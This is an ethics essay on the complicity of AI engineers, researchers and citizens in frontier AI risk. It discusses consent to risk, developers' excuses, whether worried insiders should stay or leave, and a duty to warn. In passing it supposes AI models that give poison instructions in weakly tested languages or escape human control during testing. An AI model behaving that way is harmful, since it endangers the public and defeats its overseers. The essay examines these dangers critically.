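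Derek Parfit asked whom we should count as members when we appeal to what groups together do, and Nefsky has shown how hard the question is. *Participation and Collective Harm* (2024), by Rutger van Oeveren and Jan Willem Wieland, proposes an account of membership meant to work for people who think that joining a harmful group is itself a problem. The account is also meant to make more precise the rival view that a person should help to bring about better outcomes.

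In *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland adds that participation is a matter of degree. The example is an illegal party during the coronavirus pandemic. Wieland argues that a person's reason not to join grows stronger as more people join and as the virus becomes more likely to spread, because the attitude that joining expresses changes too.

Expected value reasoning can conflict with Wieland's view. Once a party is certain to spread the virus to everyone there, one more guest may do no further harm, so a person who considers only effects has little reason to stay at home. On Wieland's view, this is when that person has the strongest reason to stay at home. The two approaches would also disagree about AI jobs. One more engineer may make less difference at a frontier company with thousands of staff than at a start-up with five, but if the large company is much more likely to build something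 dangerous, Wieland's argument implies that the engineer has a stronger reason not to join it.

Nefsky objects that reasons of this kind aren't enough on their own. She thinks we first need to explain how an individual's choice could influence the outcome, and can then add other moral considerations. This seems right for the citizen's subscription, since it would be odd to worry about which group she belongs to if the group's size affected nothing. But some cases suggest that participation matters even without influence. A shopkeeper asked to sell rope to a lynch mob should refuse, even if he can see that the mob already has plenty.

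### The wrong of imposing a risk

The bombing of Dresden killed people, but nobody has died in an AI catastrophe. So if the engineer is complicit in a wrong now, that wrong must already be happening. The best candidate is imposing a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to open. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström compares this with the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to launch. The benefits were far larger than saving five minutes, but the possible loss was also far larger than one family, nobody could calculate the odds, and OpenAI had not asked the eight billion people it might be endangering.

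GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether releasing it was wrong, just as a safe landing wouldn't excuse the taxi driver. Lepora and Goodin likewise judge a contribution by what the person could and should have expected beforehand, whether or not the wrong then occurs.

Everyone imposes some risk on strangers without asking, for example by driving to work. So whether imposing a risk is wrong must depend on its size and the reason for taking it. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but doubts that such calculations settle the matter when the probability is so small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that an extinction risk below 2% would not justify halting AI, since AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström puts the actual risk well above 10%, and warns that small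 risks add up. If every new model carried a 2% risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not after 35 of them.

Consent is also harder to define for a whole society than for a patient. If every person on Earth could veto a risky technology, nobody could build a railway, but without a veto, some people face risks they never accepted. Häggström concludes that AI companies instead need democratic consent from voters who understand the risks, in elections where AI is a central issue. A majority can accept a new airport on behalf of people who don't want one, but it is less clear that a majority in one country could accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

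People also help create risks that they bear themselves. *Analysing complicity in risk* (2008) suggests that when a risk makes people angry rather than afraid, somebody sees imposing it as wrongdoing, and that it then makes sense to ask who is complicit, including whether the people in danger are. The citizen's subscription pays a tiny part of the cost of a system that may endanger her. By paying, she may accept some of the risk to herself, but she can't accept it on her neighbours' behalf.

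People can be complicit in building AI only if building it is a joint wrong. Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible, or that building AI carefully makes the world safer than leaving it to others, will deny that it is.

### When does a participant deserve blame?

Blame usually requires that the person knew what she was doing and had some control over it. An informed person can't say that she had never heard of the danger, but she may still sincerely believe that her work is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a long-running debate about whether people must be aware that an act is wrong to be blamed for it. If they must, her sincere belief excuses her. If it is enough that she could and should have known, as Lepora and Goodin hold, then it matters how she came to her belief. An engineer who has looked for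 the best objections to her work and still thinks it is right has a better excuse than one who stopped reading about the risks when her shares became valuable.

She may also not know particulars, such as what a customer will do with a model. A drone developer quoted in *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* always worried that people might use the systems for killing, but kept working on them and asked, "do you have to stop?" *Mele's Digital Zygote* discusses the argument that developers are negligent if they fail to prevent foreseeable failures, since they have the expertise to design and train the system well. Neural networks often behave in ways nobody predicted, which complicates this argument, but a person can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the instance. The engineer couldn't have guessed which poison a stranger would ask about, or in which language, but she knew that safeguards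 are often weaker in languages that get less testing.

The engineer controls whether she helps build the system, but not whether the company builds it. An engineer with savings and three other job offers can choose much more freely than one who will have to leave the country if she loses her work visa, though neither is in the bank teller's position.

A person who did a thousandth of the work doesn't necessarily deserve a thousandth of the blame. If ten men beat someone to death, each of them is a murderer. Collins and de Haan separate what a person is to blame for from how much she is to blame for it. They use Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We can ask how much he is to blame for the death, and the answer is not at all. How much blame someone deserves depends on such things as what she intended and could have foreseen, so a person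 can contribute a little and deserve a lot of blame, or the reverse.

For people who intend no harm, though, the size of the contribution still matters. An engineer who helps decide how powerful the next model will be has a better chance of changing the result than one who fixes its error messages. The first engineer also has to ignore more if she carries on without thinking about the danger.

### The excuses developers give

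Thompson and Nissenbaum have both studied the excuses that people make when many hands contribute to a harm. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, apply their work to AI developers, who they think are central to the business of AI but whom hardly anyone treats as moral agents. According to Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame*, they identify four excuses and answer each one:

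- *Intention.* A developer says she is responsible only for the uses she intended. But if she can foresee a misuse, she should at least design the system to prevent it.
- *Ignorance.* She says nobody can predict how people will use the system. But developers choose and prepare the data, so they are in the best position to anticipate problems.
- *Compulsion.* She says her employer made her do it. But developers often have a lot of discretion, for instance over where to set a performance threshold.
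- *Inevitability.* She says progress always does some harm. That only makes it more important to reduce the harm.

These answers work well for problems like a biased hiring program, which a careful developer can often improve. They are weaker for loss of control over AI, because a developer can't design a system to prevent it if no one knows how, and being able to set a threshold gives her no say in whether the company trains a stronger model. If she has no safe way to do the work, she still has to decide whether to do it at all.

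Tricia Griffin, who led this research, had interviewed 40 developers from around the world between February and October 2022. They admitted that some AI systems do harm, but blamed a lack of knowledge or experience rather than bad intentions. Seventeen said their occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, often because the field was so new that people hadn't thought about its ethics.

They had more authority than one might expect. Of the 37 who were asked, 17 said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product to look into a possible harm. Another 13 could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Seven of the 40 mentioned cases where developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons. But many developers didn't notice how many of their technical choices were also ethical ones. One described trading off a measure of fairness against a measure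 of safety by simply picking a balance.

Another team interviewed 40 people who build predictive software for American health care. About 70% expressed some moral engagement, but mostly just an awareness that their work raised moral issues. Fewer recognised a responsibility of their own or saw an opportunity to act. The researchers also found eight ways developers played down possible harms or shifted responsibility to others.

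Both groups were small, and Griffin's interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics, so they may have cared about it more than most. Her interviews ended a month before ChatGPT was released. Neither study can show what staff at frontier companies think now that more than 1,100 of them have publicly asked for tools to slow AI development. But the studies do suggest that developers who ignore the ethics of their work are more often thoughtless than malicious.

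In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin says that companies and their chief executives should be legally liable, but that developers should have to explain their choices. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, which brought down a government. An algorithm had treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud, and the public debate never included the developers who set it up that way. She also has some sympathy for developers, who face these dilemmas with little training and few colleagues to consult. Some quietly do a bad job, or pretend that an unethical request is technically impossible.

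### Should people stigmatise AI workers?

In an online debate in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who fear extinction from AI should publicly condemn and shun those who build it, including people who work on safety at frontier companies. He says that stigma usually attaches to people, so someone who says that an industry might kill every child on Earth but still invites its engineers to dinner doesn't seem to believe it. He also thinks that laws against dangerous AI will fail without stigma, because police officers won't enforce them unless they see the conduct as wrong. He cites the campaigns against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons. He says the workers can't plead ignorance, because their own chief executives have admitted the danger. He would offer them a way to regain acceptance if they left and told the public what they had seen.

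An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable replied that most people at AI companies are either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to improve the world. The employee thought the work reduced the risk of extinction on balance, but saw "around a 25% chance that this is a horrible mistake". The employee also thought working for an AI company takes less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though AI could do much more harm, and pointed out that most AI workers don't think their work is as harmful as Miller thinks it is. But the employee accepted that many AI workers may be guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance.

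An employee who sincerely believes that her work lowers the total risk isn't reckless by her own standards, since she thinks the risk she creates is reasonable. A surgeon can reasonably perform an operation with a 25% chance of killing the patient if the patient will probably die without it. But the surgeon gets the patient's consent first, while neither the employee nor her company has asked the people who would die if the work turned out to be a mistake. Her good intentions are therefore a much better defense against the charge of malice than against Häggström's objection about consent.

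Several people who share Miller's fears wanted to condemn the work without condemning the workers. One of them would call the work an atrocity but would not call everyone who does it evil, because a decent person can do something terrible in the wrong circumstances. Calling someone evil also makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI took offence when the discussion turned to Adolf Eichmann, and said that such comparisons gave no reason to keep talking to the people who made them.

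Whether stigma would work is uncertain. Miller's examples show that moral campaigns can succeed, but most of them made a practice or a weapon shameful, so they are weaker evidence for shunning individual researchers. One critic pointed out that campaigns over tobacco and fossil fuels targeted companies and executives, and hardly ever scientists, so nobody knows what effect targeting scientists would have. The same critic thought harsh condemnation works only once most people already agree, and that before then it can make the accusers look worse than the accused. Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't realise how many others share their worry.

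Stigma would probably most affect workers who care a lot about what others think of them, or who already have doubts. If these workers are also the most likely to report a problem or refuse a dangerous task, driving them out could leave the company with a less careful staff.

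## Should a worried insider stay or leave?

People who stay at a company because they fear its staff would be less careful without them are using an old argument for taking a job one objects to. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. George can't find work, so his wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting them all. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. When George says he is against such weapons, the older man replies that the post will otherwise go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster.

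If only results count, George should obviously take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results, he becomes little more than a channel for those plans. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

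Critics say this is self-indulgent, because the people whom the weapons might kill would hardly care about George's integrity. Williams later replied that George may be thinking about the weapons rather than himself. That answers the charge of self-indulgence, but George's motive makes no difference to the victims. If the other chemist would finish the work ten years sooner than George would, his refusal would be hard to defend.

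George objected to the weapons themselves. Many worried insiders object only to building AI this fast or this carelessly, and some took their jobs because they were worried. For them, acting with integrity may mean staying to make a model safer. An engineer who believes that nobody should build the next system is much more like George.

### What leaving removes

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Few people worked on neural networks for much of his career, so he was probably harder to replace than most people who use this excuse now.

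The excuse appeals to replaceability, meaning that if one person declines to do a job, another will probably do it. Suppose the engineer produces 100 units of progress a year for her company. If she leaves, there is an 80% chance that the company finds someone who would produce 90. The replacement's expected output is 80% × 90 = 72 units, so her leaving removes an expected 28. If she is one of 400 equal researchers, each contributes about 0.9 days of a year's progress, and the company loses 28% of that, or about six hours.

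Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference:

| Case | Chance of a replacement | Replacement's output in the first year | Units that leaving removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 90 | 28 |
| The replacement starts three months late | 80% | 67.5 | 46 |
| Talent is scarce | 30% | 90 | 73 |
| The replacement is certain and keener, as in George's case | 100% | 120 | −20 |

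In the last case, leaving speeds the work up.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds little merit in the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. Hiring is imperfect, but a company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. The guide adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. But ignoring it means assuming that nobody would replace her, and for most jobs that is a worse guess than a rough estimate.

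The effect of an insider's departure also depends on where her replacement comes from. If he comes from a rival AI company where he also produced 90 units, the industry loses all 100 units of her output until the rival fills his old post. If he comes from a charity that tests AI systems, the public loses a tester. So an insider who cares about the whole race, rather than one company's place in it, should ask whether her leaving would reduce the total number of people doing the work.

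#### When the replacement cares less

Suppose the engineer also catches ten serious faults a year in her colleagues' work, and that her replacement would catch four. With an 80% chance of a replacement, her leaving lets through 6.8 more faults a year:

10 − (80% × 4) = 6.8

If each missed fault does as much harm as five units of extra progress, she should stay, because the faults outweigh the delay by 34 to 28. If each does only as much harm as three units, the faults come to about 20 and she should leave. Nobody knows the true ratio, and two engineers with the same job could reasonably disagree about it.

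*Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal for AI staff to resign, drew a reply from a commenter who advised them to stay. The commenter thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone, but argued that a typical replacement would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger.

The same reasoning applies to good work. If all of the engineer's 100 units were safety research, and the company could replace her on the original terms, her staying would add only 28 units. People often discount the harm they do because someone else would have done it, then count the good they do in full.

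#### When leaving persuades others

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the engineer's resignation leads ten colleagues to resign as well. The company would struggle to refill eleven posts at once, so say the chance of replacing each person falls to 50%. Each departure would then remove 55 units, and all eleven would remove 605. Her expected effect is:

(5% × 605) + (95% × 28) ≈ 57 units

That is twice the original figure, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case in which people follow her.

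But the colleagues most likely to follow her are the ones who share her worries. OpenAI lost many such people in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders, though the list doesn't show that any of them left because Leike did. OpenAI dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team, and in September it released o1, a model much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors.

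### An excuse that answers only one objection

Suppose a landlord asks a locksmith to help evict a family illegally by changing the locks while they are at work. Another locksmith across the road would do it within the hour. If the first locksmith does the job, he can point out that the family would have lost their home that evening anyway. That is a good reply to the charge that he caused the loss, but it doesn't answer the charge that he helped.

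The engineer is in the same position if her company is doing something wrong. The figure of 28 measures how much her leaving would change. Christopher Kutz argues, in discussing the airmen who bombed Dresden, that taking part in a wrong matters apart from its effects. If he is right, her part in the work is just as large even if many others would gladly replace her. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar view, saying there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself even if it would get done anyway.

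Now suppose the locksmith takes the job so that he can leave a back window unlatched for the family. He is still taking part, but most people would think better of him than of the man across the road, provided he does leave it unlatched. A worried insider who stays usually defends her choice in a similar way. The strength of her defence depends on what she does inside that her replacement wouldn't.

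### The case for staying

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is an unusually frank defence of joining a company that one considers dangerous. Joe Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, after almost seven years to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Carlsmith saw a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing the disaster. Carlsmith also wrote that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

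A reader commented that this looked like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. But someone can think something shouldn't happen and still try to make it less dangerous while it does. A doctor who wants boxing banned can work at the ringside. Carlsmith's new job looks a lot like the doctor's. The engineer's job is like the doctor's when she teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and like a boxing trainer's when she makes them better at everything else.

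Safety work is the most straightforward reason to stay. 80,000 Hours recommends four kinds of role at these companies: technical safety research, some governance work, designing rules for releasing models, and protecting model weights from theft. Staff in these roles can use stronger models, more computing power and more inside information than outsiders. 80,000 Hours thinks such work can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. Carlsmith likewise doesn't treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive. A new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, but her own work can push in the other direction.

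#### Influence in a crisis

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, describes influencing the company from inside in the 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*. OpenAI was drafting rules for measuring how dangerous its models were. The worst rating, "Critical", covered systems that could, for example, create a new disease capable of killing millions. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a system it knew was Critical, and a senior executive asked whether staff could not imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such a system unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI added the promise. Outsiders could hardly have achieved this, since they hadn't seen the draft.

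The success was limited because the chief executive could still overrule the group that advised on safety, and many or all of the people who spoke up had left by the time Saunders wrote.

Staff had far more power in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the board lost their seats. This is probably the clearest demonstration of the power employees of an AI company have together, and they used that power to defend the company's leader. An engineer who stays to help in a crisis should consider which side her colleagues would take.

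Even a small chance of influence could be worth a lot. If there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis in which staff objections matter, and a 2% chance that a worried insider's objection would tip the decision, she has a 1 in 500 chance each year of stopping something terrible. But her chance is zero if she would keep quiet during the crisis.

#### A better company in the lead

Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, because a leading company can share research on powerful models, show the public evidence of danger and argue for sensible regulation. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy linking stronger models to stricter safeguards, after which OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies. Carlsmith is wary, though, of any story in which Anthropic does good in a way that severely damages its business.

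Helping the more careful company win may reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly. Suppose the risk is 10% if that company builds superintelligence first and 15% if its rival does, and each is equally likely to win. The total risk is 12.5%. If extra staff raise the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, the total falls to 12.4%. But if the rival speeds up in response, and the rush adds even a fifth of a percentage point to the risk whoever wins, the extra staff will have increased the total risk.

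Saunders says that a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people because it thinks the world will be better if it wins. The essay suggests that benefits ten times as large as the harms might justify imposing a serious risk on others, but benefits 1.1 times as large can't, since the calculation could easily be wrong by more than that. In the example above, a fairly large difference between the companies produces a gain of a tenth of a point, so the argument would fail this test.

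Carlsmith also believes that the only good justification for building superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise do it. This is Hinton's excuse applied to a whole company. It is a stronger excuse for a company, because the rivals already exist and some say they will carry on whatever anyone else does. But it has the same weakness, since every company in the race can use it about the others.

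### The case for leaving

Most jobs at a frontier company speed up AI, whatever the employee intends. 80,000 Hours counts sales, recruitment and communications among these jobs, as well as research, and advises against taking any of them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. It considers "don't do work that mainly accelerates progress" a sensible rule with exceptions. One reason for an exception is that slower progress now might lead to faster progress later, because computer chips would accumulate in the meantime and the next advance could then be very abrupt.

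The guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, also says that post-training probably accelerates progress less than building bigger models does. That would have reassured our engineer at the time, but companies soon began to get some of their largest gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training, so she can't rely on the guide's claim now.

Even safety research can speed up AI development. Using human rankings in post-training, for example, began as alignment research but also made chatbots far more useful. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

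#### Lending the company a good name

Worried staff can make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Outsiders who know that thoughtful people there understand the danger may conclude that somebody has it under control. Carlsmith accepts this objection, and wrote his essay partly to show how limited an endorsement he was giving Anthropic by joining it. That helps the essay's readers, but many more people will see only that another respected expert has joined the company.

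Insiders who speak candidly about the risks but keep working can provoke anger. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, responded to Anthropic staff who had backed Jacob Coxon the day before. Newport was appalled that people could say their technology might kill everyone and then carry on building it. Newport claims they "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but no such declaration appears in the messages the essay quotes. Still, a member of the public who read Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for a safe superintelligence, and learned that Hubinger was going back to work the next morning, might well share Newport's anger.

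Newport blames a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and doesn't believe that systems built on language models can become superintelligent. Companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost nothing, according to the essay. Newport wants consumers and perhaps Congress to act, but doesn't tell staff to resign. An engineer who agreed with Newport could stay in her job and refuse to work on those agents.

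#### Money, loyalty and eight people who left

An insider's judgment may also change without her noticing. The pay is high, and people often receive shares for staying longer. 80,000 Hours points out that colleagues are mostly honest about the good they think the company does, but that companies tend to hire and keep people who believe in them. Carlsmith planned to live so that he could easily leave and cope with a fall in the value of the company's shares, and to stay in touch with people who held other views. An automated review that a reader posted under the essay warned that many worried researchers may be talking themselves into the same justification for joining. Each researcher's reasoning could sound sensible alone, but it would be suspicious if nearly all of them concluded that the best way to help was to accept a well-paid and fascinating job.

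On 5 October 2026, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, under a headline about what you would do if your employer might destroy the world. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), summarised the interviews. Some left because they feared losing control of AI, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

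Coxon told the magazine that he decided to leave after a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the following year. He had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close, but some people in the conversation no longer expected governments to act in time. He also said that staying had helped him cope with feeling powerless, because watching the next model train made him feel involved and therefore a little safer. If other insiders feel the same, some may think they have influence over events when they are only observing them closely.

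Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. As 不懂经 retells it, Wu found that both companies had a rationale that led them to build stronger models. He found that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and told itself that its competitors were too irresponsible to be allowed to win.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, tried to change the company from inside. He recalled that its leaders listened carefully, said they agreed, and then did nothing. He described the usual plan of gaining power first and doing good with it later as a "moral debt". The company takes risks today in return for good deeds it can keep postponing, since there will always be another competitor to beat.

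A researcher once told Kokotajlo that he was nothing now that he had left, and asked who would protect him. People who leave lose their salaries, colleagues, computing power and early news of what is coming. But they can find other useful work. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to audit AI companies independently. If the engineer would be leaving for a job like that, the 28 units are only part of what she gains.

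These interviews are weak evidence about what usually happens inside AI companies. The eight people interviewed had all left, so they are likely to remember the arguments they lost. The interviews also leave out quiet successes, as does the record of famous warnings. Still, they show that intelligent people who joined because of the danger can take years to conclude that they aren't reducing it.

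### Conditions written in advance

Working at a company can change a person's judgment, so it makes sense for her to decide beforehand what would make her leave. Saunders recommends that anyone in a race write down the conditions for stopping and have a plan for doing it. The essay also lists warning signs, such as being denied information, being cut off from power, and seeing bad decisions that nobody corrects.

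Carlsmith said publicly that being unable to do roughly the desired amount and type of public writing would be a strong reason to leave Anthropic. Readers can't check this by counting essays, because only Carlsmith knows how many would be enough. Another condition was concluding that the move had been a mistake, which is honest but can't protect someone whose idea of a mistake has changed. Carlsmith also said that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. The first commenter, Michael Dickens, asked what would show that the day had come, which is a good question for anyone who works there.

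The engineer might write that she will resign if:

- the company releases a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, without safeguards that outsiders have tested;
- managers stop showing her the safety results for models she works on;
- she spends more than half her time for three months making models more capable;
- she reports the same serious danger three times in a year and nothing changes.

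The condition about releases would fail if she let the company decide which models were dangerous, because companies can rewrite their own rules. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer covered employees with access to the weights, though the change may have been reasonable. Basing the condition on what a model can do is safer than using the company's name for a risk level. Even then, the condition may come too late. Coxon feared the next model Anthropic would train, and a model could escape during testing, before the company decides whether to release it.

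Losing access to test results can be a false alarm for a worried insider. The company may have become more careful about spies, which is a good reason to show secret results to fewer people. She could ask whether someone independent still sees the results.

An insider who sets limits on her own work can easily check whether she is keeping to them, but she can also easily stretch them. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try other jobs during the hiring process. According to 不懂经, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff called themselves "ants" and would readily move to a duller or less prestigious job for the sake of the mission. Among colleagues like that, refusing to move can feel selfish. She may also tell herself that making a model more capable will help with safety research, which is sometimes true.

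Counting ignored warnings has a different weakness. Leaders can always make a small change, such as adding a week of testing, and she would have to decide whether that counts. A year without success also doesn't prove that she would have no influence in an emergency. But waiting for an emergency can justify staying forever, and her influence may not last. Coxon expects models will soon come up with research ideas as good as people's. If he is right, the company will need researchers less each year and will have less reason to care if they threaten to leave.

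Any fixed rule can also require her to leave at the worst moment, such as just before the company releases a dangerous model, when one more objection from inside may be most useful. Once a condition for leaving has been met, she could tell her manager which one it is and what would have to change within 30 days for her to stay, then leave if it hasn't changed. The deadline should be shorter if the release is next week.

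She shouldn't be the only judge of whether a condition has been met. A friend with no stake in the company could keep a copy of her list and ask her about it every six months, though the friend will know only what she is allowed to tell them, and a friend who also works in AI may have changed their views in the same way she has. She will find it easier to assess the list honestly if she has a year's living costs saved and treats shares she doesn't yet own as worth nothing. She should also find out what the company will ask her to sign when she leaves. OpenAI used to threaten to take away shares that departing staff had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars, unless they agreed never to criticise the company. Saunders had planned to leave quietly until he received those terms.

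When someone can no longer keep to her principles and isn't sure what to do, Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave. That seems right for a person whose work mainly makes models stronger, because if leaving is a mistake, the company loses only a little speed. It is less clearly right for someone who checks whether the model will explain how to make a poison in a language that nobody else on her team can read.

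## Must someone who knows of a danger speak out?

Whether the engineer stays or leaves, she must decide what to say about AI when a neighbour, a journalist or a senator asks. Revealing her company's secrets raises separate questions, but she can share much of what she knows without doing so. She can say how dangerous she thinks AI is, explain the published evidence, and correct a mistake she hears at a conference. The academic and the citizen are free to say nearly everything they know.

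### A duty that people share

Suppose someone at a staff party says that a colleague plagiarised part of his book, and you know that this is only a rumour. Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Duty to Object* (2018) that you should say so. One reason is moral, since the rumour could end the man's career. The other is that people should help one another avoid false beliefs, even when those beliefs have no practical consequences.

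Nobody has time to object to every falsehood they come across. Lackey thinks that what a person must say depends partly on what other people say. If a guest at a party wrongly says that a restaurant closes at eleven, and another guest corrects him, you don't need to. If everybody else keeps quiet, your duty to speak becomes more pressing. A promise to visit a friend in hospital is different, because you still have to go even if somebody else visits her.

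The duty to speak out also depends on the speaker's standing. People with authority are more likely to change minds, and people with secure jobs risk less by trying. Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger, who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse. The abusers cut back significantly when the rebuke came from an account that looked like a white man's and had many followers. So a tenured professor has a stronger duty to speak about AI than a doctoral student who hopes for a job at a frontier company, even if they know the same amount.

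Even a professor has to choose when to speak. A colleague who raises 35 objections soon looks like a complainer, which wouldn't happen if 35 colleagues raised one each. Lackey therefore compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity, which people can mostly fulfil where and when they like. But sometimes a person has to object on the spot, as when a cancer researcher hears a speaker praise a treatment that she has tried for three years and found useless and often harmful. Likewise, the academic can ignore most of the nonsense about AI online. But if he is on a panel with a minister who says that no AI model has ever broken out of a test environment, he should correct the minister.

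#### Why the duty belongs to a group

Lackey imagines three people at a department meeting who hear a colleague wrongly say that the dean is resigning. All three know better and could correct him equally well. If each is only allowed to object, nobody does anything wrong when all three stay silent. If each is required to object, the two who keep quiet after the third has corrected him have failed in their duty. Neither result seems right. Lackey proposes that the duty belongs to the three of them together, and any one can fulfil it for the rest. If a false belief is hard to correct, fulfilling the duty may take several objections.

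Lackey argues that each member's share of the duty depends on her knowledge, credibility and security, and grows if other members don't do theirs. Liam Murphy disagrees, holding that people never have to do more than they would have to if everyone did their part. But if two bystanders see two children drowning and one won't help, the other must rescue both children, not just one.

Telling only part of what one knows can be worse than saying nothing. Suppose a witness knows that neither of two suspects is the man she saw running from a murder. If she clears only the first, the police may conclude that the second is guilty. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could similarly mislead politicians by talking to them only about fraud.

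The duty Lackey describes is to correct what others have said, but the engineer often has something new to add. Hrishikesh Joshi's duty to speak one's mind covers this too. As Joshi and McKenna summarise it in *The Duty to Listen*, everyone depends on a common store of knowledge and should help maintain it, even if they lose some standing among their friends. But they don't have to speak if doing so is likely to get them killed or seriously harmed.

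### What the law asks of bystanders

In most English-speaking countries, a strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown breaks no law. Under the common law, people are generally liable for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent.

An exception began in 1969, when a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient, which can include warning the victim. American states have since adopted different rules. Minnesota requires certain licensed professionals to report serious and specific threats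 of violence, while Iowa only permits them to.

Bachar (2024), in *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, proposes extending the exception. Bachar finds that courts tend to impose a duty to warn when four conditions hold:

- the person has relevant expertise;
- she is fairly certain about the danger;
- warning would cost her little;
- she has a position of power or some special ability to warn.

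Bachar would drop the first condition. Her "informed bystander" is anyone who has credible information about a future harm and knows something the public doesn't, even if she can't tell who the victim will be. A typical example is an employer that dismisses a sexual abuser and says nothing when he moves to a new workplace. Bachar wants a legal duty to warn for people and organisations in a special position, such as this employer. She thinks extending that duty to an ordinary colleague who happens to know might go too far, because it would expose a large and vaguely defined group to lawsuits. The colleague may still have a moral duty if the information is credible and the burden of warning is small compared with the harm.

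The citizen isn't an informed bystander in this sense, because everything she knows about AI is already public. The engineer may be one if she has watched a model explain how to make a poison during a test, because she then has credible evidence of a specific danger that outsiders don't know about. The danger she fears from a later model escaping human control is much less certain. Bachar's conditions therefore support a moral duty to report the test result to somebody who can fix the problem, at least if doing so wouldn't burden her much, but not a legal duty to warn for everyone who is afraid of AI.

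### Why everyone may wait for someone else

Thousands of people can know about a danger without any of them speaking out. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes one way this can happen. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice, but each would rather somebody else made it.

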